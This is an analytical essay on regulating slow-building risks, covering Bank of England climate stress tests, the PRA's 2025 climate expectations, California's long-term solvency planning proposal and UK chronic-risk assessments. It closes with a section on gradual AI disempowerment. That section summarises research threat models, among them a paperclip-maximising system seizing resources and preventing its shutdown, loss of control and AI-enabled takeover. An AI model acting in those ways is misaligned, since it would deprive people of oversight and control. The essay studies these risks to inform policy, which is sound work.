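The Bank of England said that a longer horizon would include more possible paths for climate policy and make firms' models more uncertain. This is probably its best argument, because banks' loss estimates for the same customer differed by a factor of ten even though the Bank had specified the paths of carbon prices and the economy. The banks would have disagreed even more if each had also had to predict climate policy.

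When Bank staff corrected the projections for weak modelling, the losses usually went up. Leaving a risk out of a capital rule because it is hard to measure amounts to estimating its losses at zero, and the exercise gave good reason to think that estimate was too low.

The Bank also argued against a special time horizon for climate change. Climate losses reach banks through ordinary defaults and falls in asset prices, so a bank would have to separate the climate part of each risk and measure it over a different period. This would be complicated, but the difficulty is also a reason to consider a longer horizon for all slow-onset risks.

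The Bank used a more circular argument against extra capital for fossil-fuel assets. It noted that these assets might become riskier only beyond the horizon that the rules now use. This explains why the rules require no extra capital for them, but it can't show that the horizon is right.

These reasons justify keeping the annual requirement, at least until someone shows that one with a longer horizon would produce a meaningful number. They give much less support to the claim that existing valuations and scenarios already cover the risks that an annual requirement misses, because the Bank mostly described what these tools should do once firms had improved their data and models.

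### Acting before the risk can be measured

Chenet, Ryan-Collins and van Lerven (2021), in *Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty*, reject the assumption that better measurement will solve the problem. Climate change involves radical uncertainty, meaning that nobody can calculate the probability of future events, because the climate, the economy and politics all affect each other over decades. They argue that markets therefore cannot price climate risk efficiently, so disclosure, scenario analysis and stress tests will have limited impact.

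*Finance, climate-change and radical uncertainty* proposes combining the precautionary principle, which justifies acting against grave harm before there is conclusive evidence, with macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole. Under this approach, authorities would take climate risk fully into account in capital rules, macroprudential policy and monetary policy. Chenet, Kedward and colleagues (2022), in a paper for the research network INSPIRE, add that financial authorities have mostly treated environmental threats as market failures, to be corrected by measuring the risks. In an article on biodiversity loss, Kedward, Ryan-Collins and Chenet (2022) discuss punitive capital requirements.

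This is a serious objection to the Bank of England's plan to close capability gaps first. If some of the uncertainty is permanent, the Bank could spend many years waiting for evidence that will never be good enough. The Bank partly recognised this when it asked what burden of proof regulators should have to meet before acting on climate change.

But radical uncertainty is also a problem for a longer capital horizon. A 99.5% test over 30 years needs a probability distribution for that period, and on this view there isn't one. The precautionary argument therefore supports tools that work without probabilities better than it supports a longer horizon.

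A concentration limit is one such tool, which the Bank said it would explore. Suppose a bank has £50 billion of capital and its supervisor limits its lending to fossil-fuel producers to £10 billion. If the bank lent the full £10 billion, every borrower defaulted and it recovered only 40%, it would lose £6 billion. The supervisor doesn't need to know how likely these defaults are to be fairly confident that the bank would survive them. Someone still has to decide which companies count as fossil-fuel producers and how large a loss is acceptable, and the limit doesn't cover other climate risks, such as mortgages on a flood plain.

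Precaution can also cause harm. In the 2021 exercise, most participants planned to reduce their exposure to the same carbon-intensive industries. The Bank of England warned that the wider economy could suffer if finance for fossil fuels shrank faster than renewable energy grew. It also worried that banks might stop lending to companies that needed the money to cut their emissions. A strict limit could make both problems worse. Such decisions affect energy prices and jobs, and Kedward and colleagues accept that their approach may need closer coordination with government to remain democratically legitimate.

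### What climate scenarios leave out

Both sides of this debate rely partly on scenarios, and the scenarios have faults. *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, published in July 2023 by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, and the University of Exeter, argued that many of the models financial firms use leave out sea-level rise, mass migration and tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change in the climate becomes self-sustaining. Some of these models therefore show implausibly little damage from extreme warming. *Planetary Solvency*, published by the same two institutions in January 2025, warned that the world economy could shrink by half between 2070 and 2090.

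Some of this criticism applies to the Bank of England's exercise. The Bank chose an extreme temperature path for No Additional Action, but left out migration, conflict and the wider economic damage if people could no longer get loans or insurance. Banks projected about half as much extra loss in this scenario, where warming reaches 3.3°C, as in Late Action, where the transition is late but successful. These projections are hard to believe as a guide to which future is more dangerous. The Bank cautioned that the damage would continue to grow after 2050, and that banks were less able to assess physical risks. Banks had also assumed that insurance would protect many of their corporate borrowers, while insurers in the same scenario planned to charge more for cover or refuse it. When the Bank's staff corrected some of the gaps in the banks' modelling, losses in No Additional Action rose to about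 the same level as in Late Action.

Some errors overstate the damage. In April 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a study in *Nature* that projected a 19% loss of global income by mid-century. Later that year the NGFS adopted a damage function based on the study. A damage function converts changes in the climate into lost economic output, so it strongly affects a scenario's results. In 2025 other economists found that excluding Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62% to 23%. *Nature* retracted the study in December 2025. By then the three researchers had corrected their analysis, which still projected a loss of about 17% by mid-century, but with more uncertainty.

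The retraction does not affect the Bank's results, because the Bank ran its exercise three years before the study appeared. But firms that used the NGFS's later estimates of physical damage have reason to recheck them. The retraction also does not resolve the actuaries' criticism, because the study left out sea-level rise and tipping points, and correcting its estimates of the effects of temperature and rainfall would not add them.

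This episode supports the Bank's caution about capital. If a supervisor had set a capital charge in proportion to the projected loss in 2100, removing Uzbekistan from the data would have cut the charge by almost two-thirds. A board using the same scenario to decide whether to keep lending on exposed coasts could probably have reached the same decision with or without Uzbekistan in the data.

### The December 2025 policy

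On 3 December 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, replaced its 2019 expectations on climate risk with *SS5/25* (2025), which it first numbered SS4/25. The new expectations took effect immediately, but firms had six months to review their practices against them and plan how to fix any shortcomings. Supervisors have been able to ask for these reviews and plans since June 2026.

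The new policy keeps the one-year requirement for insurers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) acknowledges in *PS25/25* (2025), which explains the final decisions, that one year may not align perfectly with climate risk, and it relies on scenarios in the ORSA for the longer view. The PRA requires no separate capital for climate change, but it can consider a capital add-on if the standard formula is inadequate for a particular firm. An insurer that thinks markets are underpricing climate risk may reflect this in its own capital calculation. An insurer with its own model may also use a measure other than the usual one-in-200-year loss over one year, as long as it protects policyholders equally well. However, insurers have little incentive to choose a more forward-looking calculation if it requires them to hold more capital than their competitors.

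The PRA has a better way to combine the two periods, which is to distinguish the time over which a firm might lose money from the time over which the climate changes. If investors suddenly changed their expectations about the next several decades, the shock could cause losses within one to five years. A bank can therefore use a long climate scenario to work out how severe a short financial shock might be. Such scenarios could fit into an ordinary capital assessment. They would cover sudden changes in market expectations, but not damage that builds up slowly without causing a sudden revaluation.

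For longer periods, the PRA wants firms to rely more on narrative and less on precise figures, which is reasonable after the tenfold disagreement in 2021. The PRA lets banks use their standard time frames when they assess their own capital, and keep longer scenarios for strategic planning. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, had suggested further guidance, such as requiring firms to use long time horizons and document the decisions they based on scenarios. It also wanted banks to explain clearly how the scenarios guided their actions to reduce risk.

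The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 59 responses to its draft and relaxed some of its proposals. It had expected firms to use conservative estimates where their data or models were inadequate. Firms now need only choose appropriate estimates and keep the weaknesses in mind. They also have to understand the uncertainty in their data, but no longer have to quantify it. Requiring an exact figure for uncertainty was probably unrealistic. Dropping the conservative estimates is harder to justify, because better modelling had usually produced higher estimates of losses, and Chenet and colleagues would presumably have wanted the opposite.

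Firms can also choose between reverse stress tests and a simpler analysis of how their results change with different assumptions. Some respondents had argued that a scenario in which climate change alone destroyed a firm would be too far-fetched to be informative, and preferred to add climate risks to existing reverse stress tests of the economy. This seems sensible, because the 2021 results suggested that climate losses would mostly weaken firms before some other shock arrived.

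The new expectations may influence firms most through limits on their exposure. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, says that firms should develop quantitative limits for each material climate risk, informed by scenario analysis and reverse stress tests. A limit can stop an insurer from selling too many policies on the same flood plain without changing its capital requirement. But firms set their own limits, so the value of these limits depends on how willing supervisors are to challenge ones that are too high.

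### The euro area and the United States

Other banking supervisors have moved further apart on climate risk. The European Central Bank gave euro-area banks until the end of 2024 to meet all its expectations, and in November 2025 it fined the Spanish bank ABANCA for assessing its climate risks too late. Since January 2026, European Banking Authority guidelines have required all but the smallest banks to consider environmental risks over at least ten years, although this doesn't extend the period used to set minimum capital. In the United States, the Federal Reserve ran a pilot climate exercise with the six largest banks in 2023, with no consequences for their capital. The Fed left the NGFS in January 2025, and in October it joined the two other federal bank regulators in withdrawing their climate risk principles for banks with more than $100 billion of assets. The regulators said their existing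 rules already required banks to manage all material risks. American banks can still run 30-year climate scenarios, but federal supervisors no longer ask for them in specific guidance.

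## Planning decades ahead: California's insurers and the UK's chronic risks

The federal retreat from climate guidance did not cover insurers, because US states supervise them. In October 2025 California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed that insurers plan for risks as far ahead as 2050. Three months earlier the British government had published a new analysis of "chronic" risks, national problems that build up over years, and included AI among them. Both measures try to make people look beyond the period that existing rules cover, but neither sets a capital requirement, so they are useful only if somebody acts on the results.

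### A plan to go with the capital formula

A formula known as risk-based capital sets an American insurer's minimum capital, and the insurer reports its position at the end of every calendar year. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's *California Regulatory Notice Register* (2026), California law also requires insurers to seek to hold more than this minimum, because the formula measures some risks only partly and leaves out others. The law does not specify how much more.

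Lara's department wants insurers to document how they meet this duty. The October draft of the California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025) would require every insurer domiciled in California to keep a file of any data it has on the technologies its policyholders use to reduce risk. An insurer that writes more than $50 million of premiums a year across the United States would also have to assess which emerging risks are material, meaning they could reasonably be expected to affect its underwriting, investments or operations. It would have to describe its strategy for each material risk, with projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050.

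The draft divides physical climate risks into acute risks, which come from changes in extreme weather, and chronic risks, which may be "slow-onset", with effects that grow stronger 10 to 25 years from now. Examples of chronic risks include rising seas, scarcer water and less productive farmland. An insurer must also consider the transition away from fossil fuels, and any other risk whose volatility is likely to increase over 20 years. The draft's examples of these other risks include litigation, so a similar rule in 1960 would have given an underwriter who had read the medical evidence on asbestos a place to record it, but would not have required him to read it.

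The draft's short list of technology risks covers the growth of large datasets and data processing, data quality and security, and cyber security. Insurers would have to make projections for these risks too, although the draft requires stress tests only for climate. Requiring these projections is probably the weakest part of the proposal, because nobody can say much about how criminals will break into computers in 2050, whereas oceanographers can say something useful about sea levels that far ahead.

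The draft does not name AI. In June 2026 the department began formal rulemaking and issued a press release, and the California Department of Insurance's *‘Resilience is a global responsibility’* (2026) says the rule will address AI, data quality and large datasets. The official summary in the state's register mentions "technology and innovation" but not AI. An insurer could presumably comply by examining the models it uses to set prices, or the claims it might pay after AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both are reasonable to examine, but the rule concerns insurers' solvency, so it would cover slow harm from AI only to the extent that an insurer ended up paying for it.

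### What changed in June 2026

Insurers must now assemble their analysis by 1 January 2028 and have it ready for their next financial examination, a confidential inspection by the department. A company that first crosses the $50 million threshold after 2026 must also comply.

The revised proposal also meets one of the demands that two campaign groups made the previous autumn in Public Citizen's *California Department of Insurance Long-Term Solvency Planning Proposal Response* (2025), but it does not meet most of the others.

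| What the groups asked for in November 2025 | The proposal of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Long-term targets for transition risks as well as physical ones | Included |
| Targets for underwriting and operations as well as investments | Investments only |
| Horizons of 5, 10, 20 and 30 years from the date of each analysis | Fixed at 2030, 2040 and 2050 |
| Compulsory reporting on all climate risks | Insurers report the risks they consider material |
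| Publication of the results | Confidential |
| Plans to keep offering cover to existing customers | Not required |

The fixed dates will soon cause a problem. The California Office of Administrative Law estimates that 106 insurers are affected and that about 28 will be examined each year. If the department examines the insurers in turn, it will need nearly four years to cover them all, and some of the plans completed in January 2028 will still be waiting in 2031. By then, the year covered by the short-term projection, 2030, will have passed. Moving the projection dates forward with each analysis would avoid this at almost no cost.

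The department expects an average direct cost of $1,422 per insurer. It also expects its own staff to spend 846 extra hours a year on examinations, at a cost of $81,000, or about 30 hours per examination and $96 an hour. At that rate, $1,422 would pay for 15 hours of work. The department therefore seems to think that an insurer can assess its emerging risks, stress-test its business to 2050 and set investment targets in half the time that officials need to review the result. Unless insurers have already done much of this work for other reasons, as some have, the estimate is far too low. If they have, the rule adds less than its supporters hope.

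### Objections from insurers and from campaigners

Insurers expect substantial costs. *California proposes greater ‘solvency’ oversight of insurers; industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a letter from Mark Sektnan of the American Property and Casualty Insurance Association. Sektnan pointed out that the $50 million threshold was much lower than the one for the own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), which larger American insurers also carry out. Smaller companies would have to build long-term models or hire people who could. He also argued that property insurers sell short-term policies and plan three to five years ahead, that they cannot model their own future decisions, and that the results were "unlikely to produce actionable insights".

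He is right that a property insurer cannot forecast its profits in 2050. The tenfold disagreement between British banks over the same borrowers suggests that even sophisticated firms would produce very different figures. But an insurer doesn't need an accurate forecast to notice that half its policies are in towns that are getting harder to defend from fire, or that it owns 30-year bonds issued by those towns. Because the policies are short, the insurer can stop renewing them, but that doesn't protect it from losses on the bonds.

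The short policies also explain why the campaigners are worried. An insurer that projects its wildfire losses to 2040 may conclude that it should leave the area, and leaving would be a sound way to stay solvent. The department expects the rule to reduce the risk of insurers withdrawing from the market, but it has not explained why better foresight would make them stay. Insurers could use the time to persuade customers to protect their houses, but they could equally use it to leave earlier.

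In a letter dated 28 July 2026, eleven organisations and a former California insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, asked the department to deal with this directly. Public Citizen's *Response to REG-2025-00025 Documenting Long-term Solvency Planning and Capital Needs Analyses* (2026) calls for insurers to produce plans covering 5, 10 and 20 years that show how they could keep serving their current customers and areas. This would extend a solvency rule to the availability of insurance. An insurer that covers too many houses in one canyon may need to stop insuring some of them to be sure of paying claims on the rest, so a regulator who wants both solvency and continued cover will sometimes have to choose between them.

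The letter is more convincing on materiality. It argues that insurers that decide for themselves what is material have a reason to leave risks out, particularly if the analysis might affect how much capital they must hold. It adds that an insurer that reports its risks accurately could be at a disadvantage. The groups want every insurer to cover every category of climate risk or explain why a category does not apply. EIOPA's experience supports them, since European insurers with similar exposures reached different conclusions about materiality. The extra work would be small, because an insurer with no exposure to rising seas could say so in a sentence.

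Insurers' existing climate disclosures contain little useful detail, which is a problem for campaigners who want more disclosure. Mixides (2026), in *Ceres supports California proposal on long-term insurance solvency planning*, reports an assessment by Ceres, a non-profit organisation that works with investors on climate risk. More than 83% of the insurance groups it assessed reported under all four headings of an international framework for climate disclosures, but fewer than 11% of the individual items were detailed enough to inform a decision. Reporting on the future had become weaker since 2021. Ceres supports the California rule because it would require plans as well as disclosures, but insurers may write plans that also lack detail.

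The department held an online public hearing, limited to 90 minutes, on 28 July 2026 and accepted written comments until the end of that day. In October 2026 the department's *Proposed Regulations* list still marked the rule as a current proposal, but it also marked some proposals from 2024 that way. A notice of proposed rulemaking is valid for at most a year, so the department must finish the rule by June 2027 or start again. Lara leaves office in January 2027, so a rule meant to correct for the political cycles Carney complained about may itself be decided by a successor with other priorities.

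### Acute and chronic risks in the United Kingdom

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it, the National Risk Register, to help people prepare for emergencies. For each risk, officials describe a bad but plausible scenario and estimate how likely it is and how much damage it would do. In the 2023 edition, they looked five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, and two years ahead for malicious threats such as terrorism.

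Those periods were partly a response to criticism from a House of Lords committee on risk planning. In December 2021 the committee objected that the government assessed risks over only two years, which gave departments little reason to prepare for slower ones. The government lengthened the period for non-malicious risks and decided to assess chronic risks separately.

Five years is still too short for a risk that grows. The hazard in the earlier example, which starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every five years, has a 0.7% chance of occurring in the first five years and a 20% chance in the last five of the thirty. A register with a five-year period would correctly give it a low rating today and a high one in 25 years, but today's rating would not show that the risk is growing.

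The separate assessment, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, appeared in July 2025. It defines an acute risk as an event severe enough to need an emergency response, and a chronic risk as a longer-term challenge that erodes the economy, the community, the way of life or national security. Chronic risks cause harm themselves and also make emergencies more likely or more serious. For example, climate change worsens storms, and antibiotic resistance worsens disease outbreaks.

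Separating acute from chronic risks is sensible for an emergency planner, because fire engines and temporary shelters are useful in a flood but not against a shortage of skilled workers. The distinction works less well for a risk that builds slowly and then arrives all at once, as the asbestos claims did at Lloyd's. The government's answer is to use the two documents together, which requires somebody to track when a chronic problem is about to become acute.

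#### Method and horizon

The UK Government lists 26 chronic risks under seven themes, from terrorism and climate change to plant diseases and dependence on foreign suppliers. It assesses all but one, end-to-end encryption, which officials were still reviewing. Officials decided that probabilities would be less useful for chronic risks because they are systemic and long-lasting, so they reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped how it could affect other risks.

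They also explain how a company or council can repeat the exercise. The organisation chooses several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes short scenarios in which they combine. It then works out the consequences over two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years. One of the government's examples combines cyberattacks, AI and a skills shortage. Criminals use AI to design better ransomware, and companies try to hire more people to defend against it. There aren't enough skilled people to hire, so many companies remain exposed.

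Choosing risks at random is a good idea, because people who choose deliberately tend to pick the ones they already worry about. Like other scenario methods that don't use probabilities, this one can't show which of the 26 risks should get the next million pounds. Officials considered this acceptable for a document meant to complement existing plans. They describe the document as a snapshot, with a new edition due before the end of the current Parliament. An election has to take place by August 2029, so the editions could be about four years apart, which is a long time for AI, though it hardly matters for an ageing population.

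#### Where AI belongs

The UK lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk under technology and cyber security. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government kept all the risks in the register under review, and that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

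The UK Government published the new edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks, among them cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems, a large IT failure like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and interference in democracy. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) notes that officials rated a pandemic and the loss of drinking water as the most severe risks. These accounts present AI as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common. MLex's *AI, cybersecurity at center of UK resilience plan* (2026) finds the same emphasis in a government paper on resilience, also published on 14 July, which said that frontier AI had increased the speed and scale of attacks.

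There is a good argument for treating AI this way. If an AI-assisted attack cuts off a city's water, the emergency services need to know how to distribute bottled water, whoever or whatever wrote the malicious code. A separate entry for AI could duplicate much of the register. Much of the possible harm from AI, such as growing dependence on a few companies, also has no moment at which anyone would call for an emergency response.

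But a loss of control over a capable AI system could be an emergency by the government's own definition. Responders might have to disconnect data centres or run essential services without their usual software, and they would do this better if they had practised. Existing cyber scenarios may not provide that practice, because planners usually assume that the attacker is a human with a goal and that the defenders' own tools still work. Most of the problem can fairly be called chronic, but that is a poor reason to leave out the part that could happen within hours.

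In February 2024 the science department said that it was also developing its own register of AI risks across the whole economy and would consult on it. A dedicated register could give fraud, job losses and loss of control separate entries with different time horizons, which a single chapter on AI can't easily do. It would be most useful for harms that fall between two regulators who each assume the other is handling them. When a member of Parliament asked in 2026 whether the department's risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the most advanced systems and works with national security officials (Parallel Parliament). The institute's research can improve a risk register, but another part of government has to decide how to act on each entry.

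### What a finding obliges anyone to do

California imposes the stronger legal duty to plan. A large insurer that identifies a material risk must write a strategy for it, set long-term investment targets and show this work to an examiner, who can question it. The insurer's duty to hold capital is much looser. Suppose the formula requires an insurer to have $100 million and it has $150 million. It projects that a bad wildfire season would cost it $40 million today and $90 million in 2040. Such a season would leave it $10 million above the minimum today but, if its capital stayed the same, $40 million below it in 2040. The insurer must explain how it will respond, but it already holds more than the formula requires, and neither the law nor the proposal treats $150 million as too little. It could promise to raise premiums or leave the riskiest areas by 2035, and the examiner would have no set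 standard for rejecting the plan.

In Britain, classifying AI as a chronic risk rather than an acute one affects which government document covers it and who, if anyone, has to prepare for it. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires councils, emergency services and certain other bodies to assess the risk of emergencies in their area and plan for them. The national assessment guides that work, so information about acute risks reaches people with a legal duty to prepare. The act gives nobody an equivalent duty for a problem that never becomes an emergency. The UK Government offers its analysis of chronic risks as information to support planning, and warns that the countermeasures it lists may not represent current policy. A minister could therefore agree with the whole chapter on AI without being required to act on it.

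Either government could set a trigger in advance, a level at which somebody must act. California could require an insurer to reduce its exposure or raise capital if the insurer's own 2040 projection shows it falling below the minimum. The British government could require a named minister to respond to each chronic risk assessment within a year and say what would justify stronger measures. The British version would be easy to introduce and cost almost nothing.

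A drawback of the Californian version is that the insurer makes the projections, so it could avoid the trigger by choosing a milder scenario or deciding that the risk isn't material. Some insurers may also be more candid in a confidential plan because nothing follows from it automatically. A trigger would work better if the department chose the scenario, as the Bank of England did, and if it depended on something an examiner can check, such as the share of policies in areas with a high fire risk. Such a trigger would cover only risks that already have a good measure, which at present include wildfire but very little of what the rule calls technology and innovation.

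## AI harm that accumulates slowly, worked through as a scenario

To set a trigger for slow harm from AI, a government needs an account of how the harm would build up. Most writing about AI catastrophe describes a system far more capable than people suddenly taking control, but since 2024 a few researchers have described slower ways it could happen. Critics doubt that society would be as passive as these accounts assume, but the accounts are specific enough to turn into an assessment with dates, measurements and triggers.

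### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause one. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt. In the standard example, engineers tell an extremely capable system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken society over many years. Eventually a shock that a stronger society could have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

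Her example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust the authorities riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments struggle with crises at home.

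Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, as COVID-19 showed. That connection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to expect it to be permanent, since most economies recovered from COVID-19. Her argument is stronger for a catastrophe that takes decades to repair, and she allows for this milder reading.

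### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how harm from AI could build up without a final shock. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't work without them. An employer has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers who will cooperate. If AI can do these jobs better and more cheaply, companies and governments have less reason to look after the people who used to do them.

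In the economy, companies would replace workers and leave more of their decisions to AI. As people earned less, they would also lose influence as customers. In culture, AI systems would produce more of what people read and watch. Until now, an idea that stopped a community from feeding itself tended to disappear along with the community, but this limit would weaken if machines did the work. A government that collected most of its money from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' consent. Rulers of some oil-rich countries already depend less on consent because they can pay for an army and a civil service without taxing the population much.

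Each change makes the others more likely. Suppose AI replaces a tenth of a country's workers. Income tax revenue falls, so the government relies more on tax from AI companies and becomes more reluctant to restrict them. Because these companies' systems supply much of people's news and advice, further automation comes to seem natural, and voters accept the next round of job losses more easily. This can happen without anyone planning it or AI systems seeking power, because a company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does.

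### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, Jedlička argues that both accounts leave out most of the ways people might fight back. He points out that feedback in both accounts only makes matters worse. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. The skilled professionals whose jobs are now at risk may organise better than earlier protesters did. He also thinks a uniform worldwide slide is unlikely because the European Union, the United States and China have such different institutions.

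Jedlička suggests that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause a political upheaval, which would redirect the technology before it arrived. He calls this a "social singularity".

The history of monarchy gives him some support. In an online debate, *Also very rough response*, someone who co-wrote the disempowerment paper compared people's future position to that of the British king, who has no real say in how taxes collected in his name are spent. Another participant replied that kings had not lost their powers quietly, as the executions of Charles I and Louis XVI show.

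The best reply to Jedlička is that resistance works only while employers and governments need people. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and AI could make replacing them easier every year. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The outcome therefore depends heavily on when people resist. A general strike could probably force a government to change course in 2028 but might barely interrupt production in 2045.

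Jedlička concedes that some paths could still end in disempowerment. His critique is a good reason to include organised resistance in a scenario. Leaving it out would be like assuming, as OFHEO did, that the mortgage companies would buy no new loans.

### Whether sudden risks should come first

Even someone who finds the slow route plausible might want to deal with sudden risks first. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that by the time anyone notices an AI takeover, or a coup carried out with AI, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents would be working against any remedy. Gradual problems leave time to learn, and researchers could use better AI to help solve them.

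The essayist also doubts that all humans would lose power. People would still own the companies that AI made rich, governments could tax AI's income, and the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control. The essayist offers an explicitly rough guess that total disempowerment by AI that does what its developers intend is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with unintended goals. Extreme concentration of power would also disempower nearly everyone, so most citizens would have little reason to feel reassured.

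*Also very rough response*, written by contributors to the disempowerment paper, questions whether ownership would protect people. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Someone who loses their savings today can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments might be left with nothing. Leaders might accept wealth and power for their own lifetimes in return for leaving AI in charge afterwards, and those who refused could fall behind.

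A more practical weakness of the plan to respond later is that people may not notice the change in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. In another online discussion, *gradual disempowerment*, a co-author of the original paper adds that the slow process could make a sudden takeover more likely.

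The essayist is probably right that sudden risks deserve most of the urgent research. But measuring gradual change costs little, and it can't be done retroactively. If hospitals don't record in 2026 how well doctors work without AI, researchers in 2035 will have no baseline. Underwriters at Lloyd's had decades to respond to asbestos, but the time helped them little because they watched only the claims.

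### The starting point in October 2026

In the following illustration, a government risk office carries out an assessment of a rich democracy much like the United States. The starting values are real measurements, mostly from the United States, but the triggers and future dates are hypothetical.

About 22% of American firms use AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. These figures come from answers to a Census Bureau question and appear in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), and *AI and Employment*, by Alex Tabarrok (2026). They don't measure how much a firm depends on AI, because a firm that uses it to write advertisements counts the same as one that couldn't operate without it.

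At least one AI developer relies on it far more heavily. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. A September post by Anthropic on the pace of AI development says that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic measured its own work and used its own models to rate the research. The figures also can't show whether its engineers could carry on without Claude.

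Young people may be losing the jobs in which they would have learned to work without AI. In an update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. We can't tell from the gap alone whether AI caused it or what other work these young people found.

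None of these figures measures whether people can still do the work unaided. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites studies that do. Nineteen experienced endoscopists used AI for 12 weeks to look for bowel growths that can become cancerous, and their detection rate without it was then 21% lower. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it, but students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no decline. Nineteen doctors can't represent a whole profession, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the skill would keep declining or return with practice.

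Researchers have also begun to study how people hand over personal judgements to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes users who appeared to follow AI-written scripts for personal decisions word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations that could weaken users' judgement became more common. The cause is uncertain, and people who send feedback may differ from other users, so the office could track how common these conversations are but shouldn't attach a trigger to that measure yet.

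The table lists a trigger and an action for each of the other indicators. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Indicator | Latest value | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms using AI | 22% | 50% | Essential services list the tasks they can't do without AI and how long each could wait |
| Research led by a developer's own AI | 26% at Anthropic | 50% at any frontier developer, confirmed by an outside auditor | The auditor tests whether staff can explain and repeat a sample of the work without AI |
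| Employment gap for workers aged 22–25 in exposed jobs | 19% | 30% | The government pays for trainee posts in essential services |
| Decline in unaided performance after regular use of AI | 21% among 19 endoscopists | 10% in a national sample | Professionals do one case in five without AI |

If the share of firms using AI keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 50% in 2031, or in 2029 if it keeps growing at a constant percentage rate. That level of use is harmless in itself, so the action at that point only requires essential services to provide information.

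The trigger for unaided performance could be met much sooner, because the endoscopists' decline was already twice the proposed level. If a national sample confirmed that decline, the action would be due immediately. But doctors who examine one patient in five without AI may miss growths that AI would have found. Hospitals could avoid much of this harm by having doctors practise on recordings of past examinations.

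### Three paths to 2040

In the path where reliance on AI goes unopposed, half of firms use it by 2029. By 2032 hospitals, banks and benefit offices have stopped training people to work without it. By 2035 taxes on wages raise so little that the government's budget depends on a few AI companies, which also help to write their own regulations. In 2038 a fault in one company's system delays benefit payments for several weeks. Ministers want to change supplier but renew the contract after learning that nobody could run the payments during the switch.

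In the backlash path, the employment gap for young workers reaches 30% in 2028. Graduates and unions organise strikes, and a government elected in 2029 requires essential services to keep enough trained staff to operate without AI. Services cost more and some companies move abroad. If the policy survives, the country still has its skilled staff in 2040. If the government facing the strikes suppresses them instead, reliance on AI resumes with weaker unions, and the country loses its ability to change supplier a few years later than it would have without the protests.

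In the maintained skills path, firms adopt AI as fast as in the unopposed reliance path. But once half of them use it, in 2029, essential services have to list the tasks they can't do without it. Several hospitals cope badly with a trial week without AI in 2030, so the government pays for trainees and regular practice without AI. When the same fault occurs in 2038, trained staff handle the urgent payments while ministers change supplier.

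Firms' use of AI could therefore be identical in 2038 in a country that can stop using it and one that can't. Firms' performance without AI would differ, probably several years before the fault. That performance deserves more attention than adoption, although it is harder to measure.

### Working back from the point of no return

The reverse stress test starts with people who want to stop relying on AI and can't. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they permanently lack any realistic means of restoring it. Heavy use of AI does not by itself meet these conditions. Starting with a single organisation makes it easier to see how people could reach this point.

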